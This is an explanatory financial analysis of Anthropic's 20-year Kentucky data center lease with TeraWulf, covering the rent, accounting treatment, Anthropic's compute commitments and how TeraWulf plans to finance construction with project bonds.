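# Risks of 20-year AI data center leases: Anthropic's Kentucky agreement with TeraWulf

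## The Kentucky lease and the companies behind it

A data center lease is a contract to rent a building with the power and cooling to run large numbers of computers. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have started to sign leases of 20 years or more for whole campuses. Often the landlord has barely begun to build when the tenant signs, and borrows much of the construction money based on the promised rent. If the building is late or the tenant stops paying, the tenant, the landlord, the landlord's lenders or a third company that has guaranteed the rent could bear the loss, depending on the contracts and the timing.

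Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, agreed to one such lease on July 6, 2026. It will rent a campus that TeraWulf is building in Hawesville, a small Ohio River town in western Kentucky. TeraWulf (2026), which until recently made its money mining bitcoin, announced that the lease would run 20 years and bring in about $19 billion. *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reported that contractors were still putting in the pilings in early November. TeraWulf planned to hand over the first space in late 2027.

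### The smelter site and its buyer

Hawesville's main attraction for a data center is its power lines. Century Aluminum ran a smelter there until 2022, and the plant drew roughly 480 megawatts (MW) day and night for forty years, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. The closure ended more than 600 jobs and left five high-voltage circuits largely idle, according to an energy plan that TeraWulf (2026) submitted to Kentucky's energy cabinet in August. New overhead lines can take years to build, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026), so a site that already has them can save a developer that wait.

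TeraWulf bought the property from Century in February 2026 for $200 million in cash and a 6.8% interest in the subsidiary that is developing the campus. That interest is "non-dilutive", which ordinarily means that it does not shrink when the majority owner puts in more money. TeraWulf put the total price at about $301.9 million, Data Center Frontier reported. The roughly $102 million beyond the cash covers the estimated value of Century's interest and transaction costs.

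TeraWulf had already tried the same approach in New York. Its Lake Mariner campus occupies the grounds of a retired coal-fired power station, and the company has used the grid connection there to mine bitcoin. At the end of September 2025, Lake Mariner had 245 MW of mining capacity and only 22.5 MW for computing tenants (TeraWulf, 2025). A year later, the leased capacity in operation had grown to 102 MW, and rent made up $63 million of the company's $76.2 million in third-quarter revenue, according to Griffin. Revenue from digital assets fell 69.5% over the same year, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026).

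TeraWulf could switch from bitcoin mining to leasing data centers because both businesses need a large grid connection. A miner's income moves with the price of bitcoin and doesn't depend on signing customers. A data center landlord's income is fixed years ahead, but it comes from a handful of tenants and starts only after billions of dollars of construction. In August, TeraWulf's chief executive, Paul Prager, told investors that the leasing model is to control the site, sign the customer, and then "finance it against long-duration revenue" (transcribed in AllMind's *Q2 2026 TeraWulf Inc Earnings Call*, 2026).

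### What Anthropic has rented

Data center landlords price their space by power rather than floor area. They usually measure it as critical IT load, the electrical power available to the servers, excluding cooling and other building use. Anthropic has rented about 401 MW of critical IT load. The campus's electricity contract allows up to 482 MW, leaving up to about 81 MW for cooling and the rest of the site.

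The 401 MW will be spread across three buildings, each divided into data halls, the rooms that hold the servers. TeraWulf will hand over the halls in stages. Each hall's commencement date is the day Anthropic receives the finished hall and its rent begins. In July TeraWulf expected to deliver the first capacity in the second half of 2027 and all of it by early 2028. By November the schedule ran from late 2027 through the second quarter of 2028. Anthropic has committed to pay rent for 20 years and may then extend the lease twice, by five years each time, for a total of up to 30 years.

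TeraWulf announced the deal as one lease, but in November it referred to leases across the three buildings. These are covered by three credit support agreements, in which Google promises to meet some of Anthropic's obligations if Anthropic fails to (Moadel (2026), in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*). A TeraWulf subsidiary, rather than the parent company, is the landlord and signed with Anthropic, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Surges on $19B Anthropic AI Lease, $450M Fluidstack JV Exit*. Developers commonly set up a separate company, called a project subsidiary, to own one site, sign its lease and owe its debt, so that problems at one campus do not automatically spread to the whole group.

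TeraWulf supplies the land, buildings, power connection and cooling, and will keep about 95 people on site to operate them. Anthropic supplies the servers and its own staff. In the energy plan, TeraWulf estimated its own share at $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion and Anthropic's at about $10 billion. The estimate for TeraWulf's share is already somewhat out of date. It assumed about 370 MW of computing capacity at $9.5 million to $10 million per MW, but in November TeraWulf expected to pay $10 million to $12 million per MW. For 401 MW, that comes to between $4.0 billion and $4.8 billion. Even at the top of that range, Anthropic's share would be about twice TeraWulf's.

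### What "$19 billion of contracted revenue" means

Contracted revenue is the total rent that a lease should bring over its initial term, without deducting costs or discounting later payments. TeraWulf has to build the campus, run it and pay interest out of the $19 billion, so the figure is not profit. Anthropic does not owe the sum today, since rent on each hall begins only when TeraWulf delivers that hall. The figure also excludes the extension years. If Anthropic used both extension options, the total would reach about $33 billion, as TeraWulf (2026) stated in its second-quarter results.

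Spreading the rent over 20 years makes it worth much less than the same sum paid upfront. If it came as 20 equal yearly payments of $950 million, an investor who wanted an 8% annual return (a rate chosen only for illustration) would value the payments at about $9.3 billion on the day the rent began, or about half the headline figure.

The $19 billion averages $950 million a year over 20 years, or about $2.4 million a year for each of the 401 MW. In the industry's usual measure, that is roughly $197 per kilowatt per month. In TeraWulf's last big deal before Kentucky, the cloud company Fluidstack leased 168 MW of critical IT load in Abernathy, Texas, for 25 years, for about $9.5 billion. That works out to $188 per kilowatt per month, about 5% less than in Kentucky. Anthropic's rent therefore looks ordinary compared with TeraWulf's other recent business, though two leases from one landlord are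 thin evidence about the market.

Anthropic will pay less than $950 million in the first year and for some years after that. One reason is that TeraWulf will hand over the campus in phases, and when a third of it is open, Anthropic pays about a third of the rent. TeraWulf can expect very little rent in calendar 2027, and only part of a full year's rent in 2028 even if everything arrives on time.

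The other reason is that the rent rises. Data Center Frontier mentions contractual escalators, clauses that raise the rent by a set amount at set intervals, but doesn't give the rate. TeraWulf's totals allow an estimate. The ten extension years would add about $14 billion, or $1.4 billion a year, nearly 50% more than the average for the first 20 years. If the rent rises at a constant rate for all 30 years, with no reset when Anthropic extends, a rate of about 2.7% a year fits both totals. The rent would then be around $730 million in the first full year, or about $150 per kilowatt a month, and about $1.2 billion in the twentieth year.

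Because both totals are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 2% to 3.4%, and the first-year rent could be between about $660 million and $800 million. Throughout these ranges, the simple average overstates what TeraWulf will collect in its early years, when its debts are newest, and a large part of the $19 billion arrives in the 2040s.

### Who pays for electricity, tax and insurance

How much of the rent TeraWulf keeps depends on who pays the running costs. In a triple-net lease, the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, and the landlord keeps nearly all the rent as income. In a gross lease, the landlord pays those costs out of the rent. In a modified gross lease, the contract divides the costs between landlord and tenant. Any data center lease needs a separate clause for electricity because the bill is so large.

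The electricity bill at Hawesville goes first to TeraWulf, whose subsidiary Justified DataPower signed the power contract with two cooperatives, Big Rivers Electric and Kenergy. The cooperatives will buy the power on the regional wholesale market and pass on the cost dollar for dollar. Kentucky's Public Service Commission approved the arrangement in August, according to w.media's *Kentucky regulators approve 482 MW power deal for TeraWulf’s Justified Data Campus* (2026). In a severe grid emergency, TeraWulf must cut its use before households face rolling blackouts (WEKU, 2026). The contract's initial term is 15 years, five fewer than the lease, followed by rolling five-year extensions.

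TeraWulf's tax estimates imply that electricity will cost roughly $233 million a year at full operation, though its energy plan does not state an expected power bill. The company expects a 3% local tax on electricity purchases to raise about $7 million a year and the state's 6% sales tax to raise about $14 million. The electricity cost would equal a quarter of the average rent and nearly a third of the rent estimated above for the first full year. Local property taxes would add more than $15 million in the first full year.

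TeraWulf's July announcement did not state whether Anthropic reimburses any of these costs, so it does not establish that the Kentucky lease is triple-net. TeraWulf's 2025 leases with Fluidstack at Lake Mariner offer a hint. They were modified gross leases with annual escalators, and TeraWulf expected to keep about 85% of the rent after site-level costs, according to cryptonewz (2025). If TeraWulf paid for Hawesville's electricity out of the rent, it could not keep close to 85%, because the power alone would take more than 15%. Anthropic therefore most likely pays for the electricity, directly or indirectly. There is much less evidence about who pays property tax and insurance. These costs are smaller, but if TeraWulf bears them, they reduce the money available to service its debt.

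### A large contract for a small landlord

TeraWulf's shares traded at $12.04 on November 4, according to Moadel, and the company had 498.9 million shares outstanding at the end of June. Those figures imply a market value of about $6.0 billion, less than a third of the rent TeraWulf expects from this lease. Average annual rent from Hawesville would be about three times TeraWulf's annualized third-quarter revenue.

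That last comparison is slightly exaggerated because TeraWulf is still opening buildings at Lake Mariner. Griffin reported that the company expects its leases to be bringing in about $700 million a year by the end of March 2027. Hawesville would roughly double that rental income in its first full year, and all of the increase would come from a single tenant.

TeraWulf expects Anthropic to spend about $10 billion on servers for the Hawesville buildings, slightly more than ten years of average rent there. In 2025, before it had any agreement in Kentucky, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, including data centers in Texas and New York that it would develop with Fluidstack.

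## What the lease commits Anthropic to pay

Once TeraWulf hands over a hall, Anthropic owes rent on it for 20 years, no matter how much it uses the servers inside. If the chips arrive six months after the handover, Anthropic pays six months' rent on an empty hall. If half of the 401 MW sat idle, the average rent of $197 per kilowatt per month would work out to $394 for each kilowatt in use.

Electricity is the main cost that falls when servers are off, and part of that bill is fixed too. TeraWulf's *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet* puts the company's transmission charges at more than $10 million a year. These charges depend on the capacity it reserves, not the power it draws. One of the cooperatives' surcharges also rises per kilowatt as the campus uses less. TeraWulf owes these charges to the cooperatives and probably recovers them from Anthropic with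 the rest of the electricity bill.

### Whether Anthropic can leave early

Depending on its lease, a tenant that no longer wants a building may be able to terminate early, normally for a fee. It may also be able to sublet the space to another company while staying liable to the landlord. Or it may be able to assign the lease, which transfers the whole contract to another company and sometimes releases the original tenant from further liability.

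Press accounts of the Kentucky deal give the lease's length, capacity and expected rent, but not its terms on termination, subletting or assignment, so they don't establish the minimum Anthropic could end up paying. In July TeraWulf (2026) described the $19 billion as "contracted revenue", which suggests a firm commitment but doesn't prove one. Anthropic described its commitments more generally in its prospectus, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) quotes the prospectus, which states that certain power and data center arrangements "have initial terms of 20 years with annual escalators". These arrangements include take-or-pay terms, under which a buyer pays for a service whether or not it uses it. The Kentucky lease matches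 the description on length and probably on rising rent, but the description covers several deals, so the take-or-pay terms may not apply to Kentucky.

The cautious assumption is that Anthropic cannot end the lease early cheaply. If rent rises as estimated earlier, Anthropic would still owe about $10.8 billion after ten years, more than half of the total.

The power contract's initial term is five years shorter than the lease's, and it is unclear from accounts of the deal whether Anthropic's rent would fall if TeraWulf could not extend the contract on acceptable terms.

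### How shorter contracts compare

A company can rent computing from a cloud provider by the hour and stop the same day. The provider charges more for this flexibility because it owns the building and the servers and loses money when they sit idle. The provider may also run out of capacity when demand surges.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, which owns large AI computing sites, is longer but still easy to leave. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. The payments from December 2026 to the end of the term total $37.5 billion, but Anthropic could cut that to roughly $3.75 billion by giving notice. The SpaceX contract costs nearly 16 times as much per year as the average rent in Kentucky, but the total Anthropic can't avoid paying is much smaller than under the Kentucky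 lease.

SpaceX can also give notice, so Anthropic could lose capacity at two data center clusters within three months, perhaps when it could find no replacement. A 20-year lease guards against that, and the two extension options let Anthropic keep the Hawesville buildings for another decade.

Cloud contracts can also be long and rigid. In April 2026 Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending regardless of how much customers use its models. But Amazon owns the computers in its cloud and has to replace them, while Anthropic has to replace the ones at Hawesville.

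| Contract | Length | What Anthropic gets | Price | Known way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental by the hour | None | Running computers | Varies | Stop using them |
| SpaceX | Through May 2029 | Running computers | $1.25 billion a month | 90 days' notice by either side |
| Amazon cloud services | 10 years | Running computers and other services | More than $100 billion | None reported |
| Hawesville lease | 20 years, plus up to 10 | Buildings, power connection and cooling | About $19 billion | None reported |

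The Kentucky lease belongs to a newer part of Anthropic's business, now called Anthropic Direct, in which Anthropic leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings that other companies run for it. The $50 billion program with Fluidstack, announced in November 2025, was the first major build-out Anthropic took on directly instead of through a cloud company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025).

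### The servers cost more than the building

Besides rent, Anthropic must pay for servers, which TeraWulf estimates will cost about $10 billion, and it will have to replace them several times over 20 years. Servers break down with age, and newer chips usually do more work with the same electricity. Hawesville has a fixed supply of power, so an old server there uses power that could run a better one. Global Data Center Hub reported that Anthropic's equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom run for five years, which gives some idea of how long Anthropic expects a generation of hardware to be worth paying for.

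Suppose Anthropic fills the whole campus with servers on the first day for $10 billion, replaces them all at once every five, six or seven years, and gets nothing for the old ones. The table shows the total bill over 20 years, excluding interest, if the price of a full set stays the same, rises by 3% a year or falls by 3% a year.

| Servers replaced every | Years in which Anthropic buys a set | Constant price | Price rises 3% a year | Price falls 3% a year |
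|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0, 5, 10, 15 | $40 billion | $51 billion | $32 billion |
| 6 years | 0, 6, 12, 18 | $40 billion | $53 billion | $31 billion |
| 7 years | 0, 7, 14 | $30 billion | $37 billion | $25 billion |

At constant prices the servers cost $30 billion to $40 billion, or 1.6 to 2.1 times the rent. The six-year row is probably too high, because Anthropic would be unlikely to buy a full set in year 18, with two years left on the lease, unless it planned to extend. It would more likely keep the old machines running and spend $30 billion in total. But TeraWulf gave the $10 billion estimate alongside a plan for 370 MW of computing capacity, and Anthropic has since leased 401 MW. If server costs scale with capacity, every figure in the table rises by about 8%.

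The table also leaves out the potentially large cost of refitting the halls for new equipment. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, plans an 800-volt direct-current power system that would let a single rack of servers draw 500 kilowatts instead of 50, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. A hall designed for today's racks might need new wiring and cooling to support the new ones. The lease determines whether Anthropic or TeraWulf would pay for that work.

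Anthropic can lease chips as well as buildings, so it doesn't need $10 billion in cash for each set. In one arrangement, a separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, capefearadvisors reported. Leasing spreads the cost but adds interest. At 8% a year, again an illustrative rate, a $10 billion set would cost about $2.5 billion a year for five years, or $12.5 billion in all.

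Anthropic owes the rent by contract, but it can decide in the 2030s whether to buy the later sets of servers. If AI computing had become unprofitable by then, the company could keep the old machines and save the money, but it would still be paying rent on a campus that was falling behind those of its competitors.

Rent averages $950 million a year. A $10 billion set of servers, with its cost spread over five to seven years, adds $1.4 billion to $2.0 billion a year, and electricity adds about $233 million if Anthropic pays for it. In total, the campus would cost Anthropic between $2.6 billion and $3.2 billion a year, about a third of it rent.

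### Kentucky within Anthropic's finances

Anthropic can easily afford this one campus. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, up from $11.555 billion in the second quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At the third-quarter rate, annual revenue would be $67.8 billion. The average Hawesville rent is about 1.4% of that, and the whole campus, including servers and electricity, is 4% to 5%. Even if revenue fell by half, the rent would be less than 3% of revenue.

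Anthropic's total commitments are a greater risk than the Kentucky lease, whose rent is about 2% of the total. In the version of its prospectus filed on November 2, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

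Press coverage in October gave other totals. Forlini (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to spend up to $567 billion on compute, and Kahn put the commitments at as much as $750 billion. The first version of the prospectus left the overall figure blank, and several of the amounts it did give overlap, so reporters got different totals depending on which amounts they added.

The timing of Anthropic's commitments matters more than their total. 金融界's *谷歌为190亿美元AI数据中心租约提供信用支持，Anthropic算力支出激增77%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, cites analysts at the research firm Bernstein, who were writing mainly about OpenAI. They advise investors to check whether a computing contract can be cancelled, how long it lasts and when the capacity actually starts running. According to the November 2 figures in Anthropic's filings, $447.5 billion of the commitments fall before the end of 2030. On the November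 10 figures, it is $451.6 billion, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

If these sums are spread evenly within each period, Anthropic owes about $71 billion in the first year, about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030, and about $30 billion a year from then until 2045. The first year's payments are slightly more than the annualized third-quarter revenue. Payments are highest in the years when the Hawesville halls open and Anthropic has to fill them with servers.

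Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing in the third quarter. For $117 billion a year to be the same share, it would need about $200 billion a year in revenue, roughly three times its third-quarter pace. Reaching that level by the middle of 2029 would require revenue to grow by nearly 50% a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, put the growth at 47% in the third quarter alone, after 144% in the second. Growth could therefore slow a great deal and still be enough, but revenue would have to keep rising.

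Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, Nolan reported, and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together these would cover the first year's commitments three times over without any revenue, but only about half of what falls due by the end of 2030. Anthropic also has to pay salaries and other costs.

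Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to spend. Kahn reported that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. This is less than a sixth of the $70.7 billion Anthropic is due to pay in the 12 months from September, and some of that revenue will arrive after those 12 months. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, and such contracts would narrow the gap. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan.

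### How the accounts treat a lease that has not begun

The Hawesville rent does not yet appear as a debt on Anthropic's balance sheet. Under US accounting rules, a tenant records a lease on its commencement date, adding a liability equal to the present value of the remaining fixed rent and a roughly equal asset for the right to use the building. Until then, if the lease is significant, the tenant only has to describe it in the notes to its accounts.

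The obligations disclosed in the notes to Anthropic's accounts have therefore been growing much faster than its balance sheet. Its commitments under leases signed but not yet begun rose from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to about $321.4 billion on June 30, 2026, Global Data Center Hub reported. In the same six months, Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment. The $321.4 billion excludes the Kentucky lease because Anthropic signed it on July 6. That lease is presumably part of the roughly $245 billion in further obligations that Anthropic took on after June.

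The lease liability on Anthropic's balance sheet will be well below $19 billion. If the lease of every hall commenced on the same day and rent followed the path estimated above, the liability would be about $8.7 billion at a discount rate of 8%, or $10.4 billion at 6%. In practice, it will grow in steps as TeraWulf delivers the halls. The calculation excludes the extension years unless Anthropic is reasonably certain to use them.

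Accounting rules can also make the early rent look higher than the cash Anthropic pays. If the lease counts as an operating lease, the usual treatment for an ordinary rental, Anthropic spreads the fixed rent evenly over the term. It would then report a cost of about $950 million in the first full year while paying TeraWulf about $730 million. In the later years, it would pay more than it reports.

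A cloud contract is usually a purchase of services, not a lease, if the customer doesn't control particular machines or space. The customer records the cost as it receives the services. Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments at the end of June. A lease appears on the balance sheet as one large debt, but any of these commitments that are for services never will.

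*Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* suggests that AI companies preparing to sell shares use such arrangements to show investors high future profit and low future debt. The accounting did help Anthropic in that respect, because it went public about a year before the first Hawesville hall is due, when its balance sheet still left out most of what it owes. But the notes in its prospectus disclosed the total commitments, and the lease liability will reach the balance sheet once the halls open.

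### Why Anthropic might still want the lease

Anthropic signs long contracts mainly because it keeps running out of computing power. In the prospectus, it says that "customer demand exceeds available compute" and admits that it has underestimated its needs in the past. OpenAI is also short of computing power. In mid-2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described hard choices about which models to train and which products to expand, and doubted that the shortage would ease soon.

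The lease also secures a site with its power lines already in place. If Anthropic waited until it was sure of its needs, a competitor might take the site first. Leasing the building early also lets Anthropic put off the larger decision about which chips to install. It runs its models on four families of chips, and its stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are specialized chips that run AI models). But Anthropic arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so it would have to choose the chips for halls that open in late 2027 by about the end of 2026.

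Anthropic pays heavily for these advantages. At an 8% discount rate, the rent's present value is about twice the $4.0 billion to $4.8 billion that TeraWulf expects to spend on construction. Some of the difference covers the land and 20 years of running the site, and some compensates TeraWulf for finding the site and taking the risk of building there. Anthropic had enough cash to build its own campus, but it didn't own this site.

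Having too little long-term computing capacity helped push Anthropic from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Computing costs rose from $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, an increase equal to about 80 cents of each additional dollar of revenue. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

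Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan reported that the adjusted operating margin, which leaves out the donation charge and pay in shares, still fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the short-term contracts. Anthropic did not put a number on "significantly more", but if the short-term capacity cost 13% more than long-term capacity, the extra came to about $570 million, as much as the whole quarterly loss.

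The size of the premium also determines how much idle capacity Anthropic can tolerate. If short-term computing costs 50% more and Anthropic can buy exactly as much as it needs, a long contract is cheaper as long as Anthropic uses more than two-thirds of the capacity it has committed to. With a premium of 25%, it has to use more than 80%. These thresholds apply over the life of the contract, and a premium from the 2026 shortage is weak evidence about prices in 2036. The Hawesville campus also can't relieve the present shortage, because its first hall opens in late 2027 at the earliest.

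Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that with too little computing capacity, Anthropic would lose customers to competitors, and with too much, it might not earn enough to pay for it. EconoTimes reported that he described planning around a slow-growth case near the 10th percentile, which Anthropic expected to beat about nine times in ten. Anthropic signed the Kentucky lease seven months later, and by then its leases that had not yet started had grown more than sixfold. If Anthropic still plans this way, its slow-growth case must now assume far more revenue than it did in December 2025.

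## How the developer borrows against the lease

TeraWulf plans to borrow about five-sixths of the money it needs for the Hawesville campus and repay the debt from Anthropic's rent. By early December 2026 it had not yet raised the debt. It was preparing to sell about $5 billion of bonds, up from the $3.5 billion it had discussed in July, but had not set their interest rate.

### From a signed lease to a loan

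A project subsidiary, newly formed and with no other business, first signs the lease as landlord, which gives it the right to 20 years of rent. That subsidiary, or a holding company just above it, then sells bonds to large investors and pledges the site, the buildings and the rent as security. It spends most of the proceeds on construction and keeps some to pay interest until the first hall opens and rent begins. The rent then pays the site's operating costs, followed by the interest and principal due on the bonds. TeraWulf gets what is left, if the bond terms let the subsidiary pay it out.

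The best guide to the Kentucky bonds is TeraWulf's bond sale of October 2025. Its subsidiary WULF Compute sold $3.2 billion of bonds to expand the Lake Mariner campus in New York. They pay 7.75% a year and fall due in October 2030. TeraWulf described the sale as a "blueprint" for funding its later sites.

WULF Compute's lenders have a first claim on nearly everything that it and its three subsidiaries own, according to the debt note in TeraWulf's 2025 annual report, which edgar.tools reproduces. They also hold a pledge over the shares in WULF Compute, so after a default they could take over the whole company with its leases in place. The company would usually be worth more that way than its buildings and equipment sold separately. The lenders' security also includes a lockbox account belonging to the tenant, Fluidstack. A lockbox is a bank account that lenders control, so payments into it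 reach them before anyone can spend the money elsewhere.

The terms also limit WULF Compute's ability to take on more debt, sell assets or pay dividends to TeraWulf while it owes the money. Twice a year it has to offer to buy back notes with its excess cash. If it defaults, the lenders can demand the whole balance at once.

In return, the lenders accept limited recourse, so they can't ordinarily collect from the parent company, TeraWulf, if the project fails. But at Lake Mariner, TeraWulf gave a completion guarantee, promising to provide whatever WULF Compute needs to finish the buildings on time. The parent is therefore most exposed during construction. Once the halls are open, the lenders depend mainly on the campus and its rent, and on Google's promise of support if the tenant fails. TeraWulf described the guarantee as customary, so Kentucky's lenders will probably want one too.

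### Why lenders study the tenant and the length of the lease

Almost all the income at Hawesville will come from Anthropic, whereas an ordinary borrower may sell to thousands of customers. The bonds can therefore be only about as safe as Anthropic's promise to pay, unless a stronger company guarantees the payments.

The tenant at Lake Mariner was a young cloud company, and investors relied heavily on Google's support. That support attracted more than $10 billion of orders for the $3.2 billion of notes, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Orders eventually passed $11 billion. The sale was the largest high-yield bond sale led by a single bank since the 1989 takeover of the food and tobacco company RJR Nabisco, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Miner Evokes ‘Barbarians at the Gate’ With Huge Junk Deal* (2025).

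Even so, the ratings agencies Moody's and Fitch rated the notes Ba2 and BB, both two steps below investment grade. Investors demand more interest on such bonds, known as high-yield or junk bonds, because the risk of default is greater. Even with Google's promise, the agencies evidently saw the project as riskier than Google itself, probably in part because the buildings were still unfinished.

Developers can borrow at lower rates when a project has a stronger tenant or gives lenders more protection. *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a yield of 6.25% on bonds for a Texas data center that Amazon has leased for 15 years. Hut 8, another company with roots in bitcoin mining, sold $4.25 billion of project notes with an investment-grade rating (Hut 8, 2026). On $5 billion of debt, borrowing at 6.25% instead of 7.75% saves $75 million a year.

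The length of the lease determines how slowly the project can repay its debt. If it borrows $5.25 billion at 7.75% and repays it in equal yearly instalments, each instalment is about $525 million over 20 years, or about $774 million over ten. The ten-year instalment is more than the $730 million of rent estimated earlier for Hawesville's first full year, so a ten-year lease at the same rent couldn't support that much debt unless lenders were willing to count on rent from a second tenant.

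### What TeraWulf has already borrowed

TeraWulf has borrowed in two main ways since 2024. Its project companies have sold notes secured on a particular campus, and the parent has sold unsecured convertible notes, which investors can exchange for value based on TeraWulf's share price if it rises far enough.

| Sold | Borrower | Amount | Interest | Due | Secured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | TeraWulf | $500 million | 2.75% | February 2030 | Nothing |
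| August 2025 | TeraWulf | $1.0 billion | 1% | September 2031 | Nothing |
| October 2025 | WULF Compute | $3.2 billion | 7.75% | October 2030 | Lake Mariner, New York |
| October 2025 | TeraWulf | $1.025 billion | 0% | May 2032 | Nothing |
| December 2025 | Flash Compute | $1.3 billion | 7.25% | 2030 | Abernathy, Texas |

The Lake Mariner notes cost nearly $250 million a year in interest at first, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Prices Record $3.2B Bond Deal at 7.75%* (2025). TeraWulf also paid $105.4 million in fees and other issuance costs, which raises the effective interest rate to 8.7%.

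Flash Compute was a joint venture between TeraWulf and Fluidstack (Paul, Weiss, *TeraWulf Joint Venture Completes $1.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering*, 2025). Its notes run for five years, while Fluidstack's lease in Abernathy runs for 25. The project has to refinance the notes, but TeraWulf no longer has a share in it, having sold its 50.1% stake in July 2026 to investors led by Fluidstack (Oladimeji, *TeraWulf Seeks $3.5 Billion to Build Data Center for Anthropic*, 2026).

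The convertible notes look much cheaper than the project notes. The three issues total $2.525 billion and cost about $24 million a year in interest. Investors accept the low interest because they may profit from converting the notes into shares. The 2030 notes convert at about $8.48 a share, the 2031 notes at $12.43 and the 2032 notes at $19.94. With the shares at $12.04 in early November, only the 2030 notes were worth more converted than repaid. If the price stays there, TeraWulf will have to repay the other two issues with just over $2 billion in cash. It would also need some cash for any notes that convert, because it must settle conversions in cash or in a mix of cash and shares.

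TeraWulf added shorter-term financing in 2026. In March it arranged a $500 million bridge facility, a short loan that a borrower expects to replace with longer-lasting finance. TeraWulf's accounts (2026) show $100 million of new short-term borrowing by the end of that month, presumably from this facility. The company also arranged a revolving credit facility, which lets it borrow, repay and borrow again up to $250 million. In April it sold about $1 billion of new shares. Shares outstanding rose from 425 million at the end of March to 498.9 million at the end of June, probably mostly because of that sale.

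Money raised by selling new shares doesn't have to be repaid, but existing shareholders end up with a smaller part of the company. Someone who owned 1% of TeraWulf at the end of March and bought no more shares owned about 0.85% three months later.

TeraWulf borrowed most of this money before it was collecting much rent. In the first quarter of 2026, it had $67.1 million in interest expense and $34.0 million in revenue. At the end of March, its liabilities exceeded its assets by $78 million. This shortfall overstates TeraWulf's financial trouble because the liabilities included $1.06 billion for warrants (rights to buy TeraWulf shares). The warrant liability increases when the share price rises. TeraWulf also had $3.1 billion in cash, some of it restricted to particular uses.

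### The Kentucky bond sale

TeraWulf began discussing debt for Hawesville within days of announcing the lease. In July its chief financial officer, Patrick Fleury, described a financing of about $3.5 billion that Morgan Stanley would probably lead. It would combine high-yield bonds with TeraWulf's first leveraged loan, according to 金融界's *TeraWulf(WULF.US)拟融资35亿美元建设AI数据中心 首次进军杠杆贷款市场* (2026). Leveraged loans go to companies that already have a lot of debt or a low credit rating. Their interest rates usually move with a market benchmark, while bond rates are normally fixed. Fleury expected some of the banks behind the $250 million revolving facility to take part.

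By December the plan had grown, and press accounts no longer mentioned the loan. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that TeraWulf would sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds through Morgan Stanley and add about $1 billion of its own money. The bonds had not yet been rated or priced. *The AI Debt Squeeze* (Ad Valorem, 2026), an AI-generated market note that cites Bloomberg, dates the launch to December 7 and puts the sale at about $5.25 billion of five-year bonds, with the interest rate not yet set.

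TeraWulf therefore needs 50% more debt than the July figure of $3.5 billion, though the two amounts may not cover exactly the same work. Faisal describes the July figure as debt for the first phases, while the December bonds are for all three buildings and their power infrastructure. With TeraWulf's $1 billion, the bonds would provide $6.25 billion, well above the $4.0 billion to $4.8 billion that TeraWulf's cost per megawatt implies.

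Interest during construction explains part of the gap. At 7.75%, interest on $5.25 billion of bonds would be $407 million a year, and would total roughly $575 million by the time the last hall opens in spring 2028. Issuance costs at the Lake Mariner rate would add about $170 million. That still leaves at least $700 million unexplained, some of which may be for cash reserves or work not included in the cost per megawatt.

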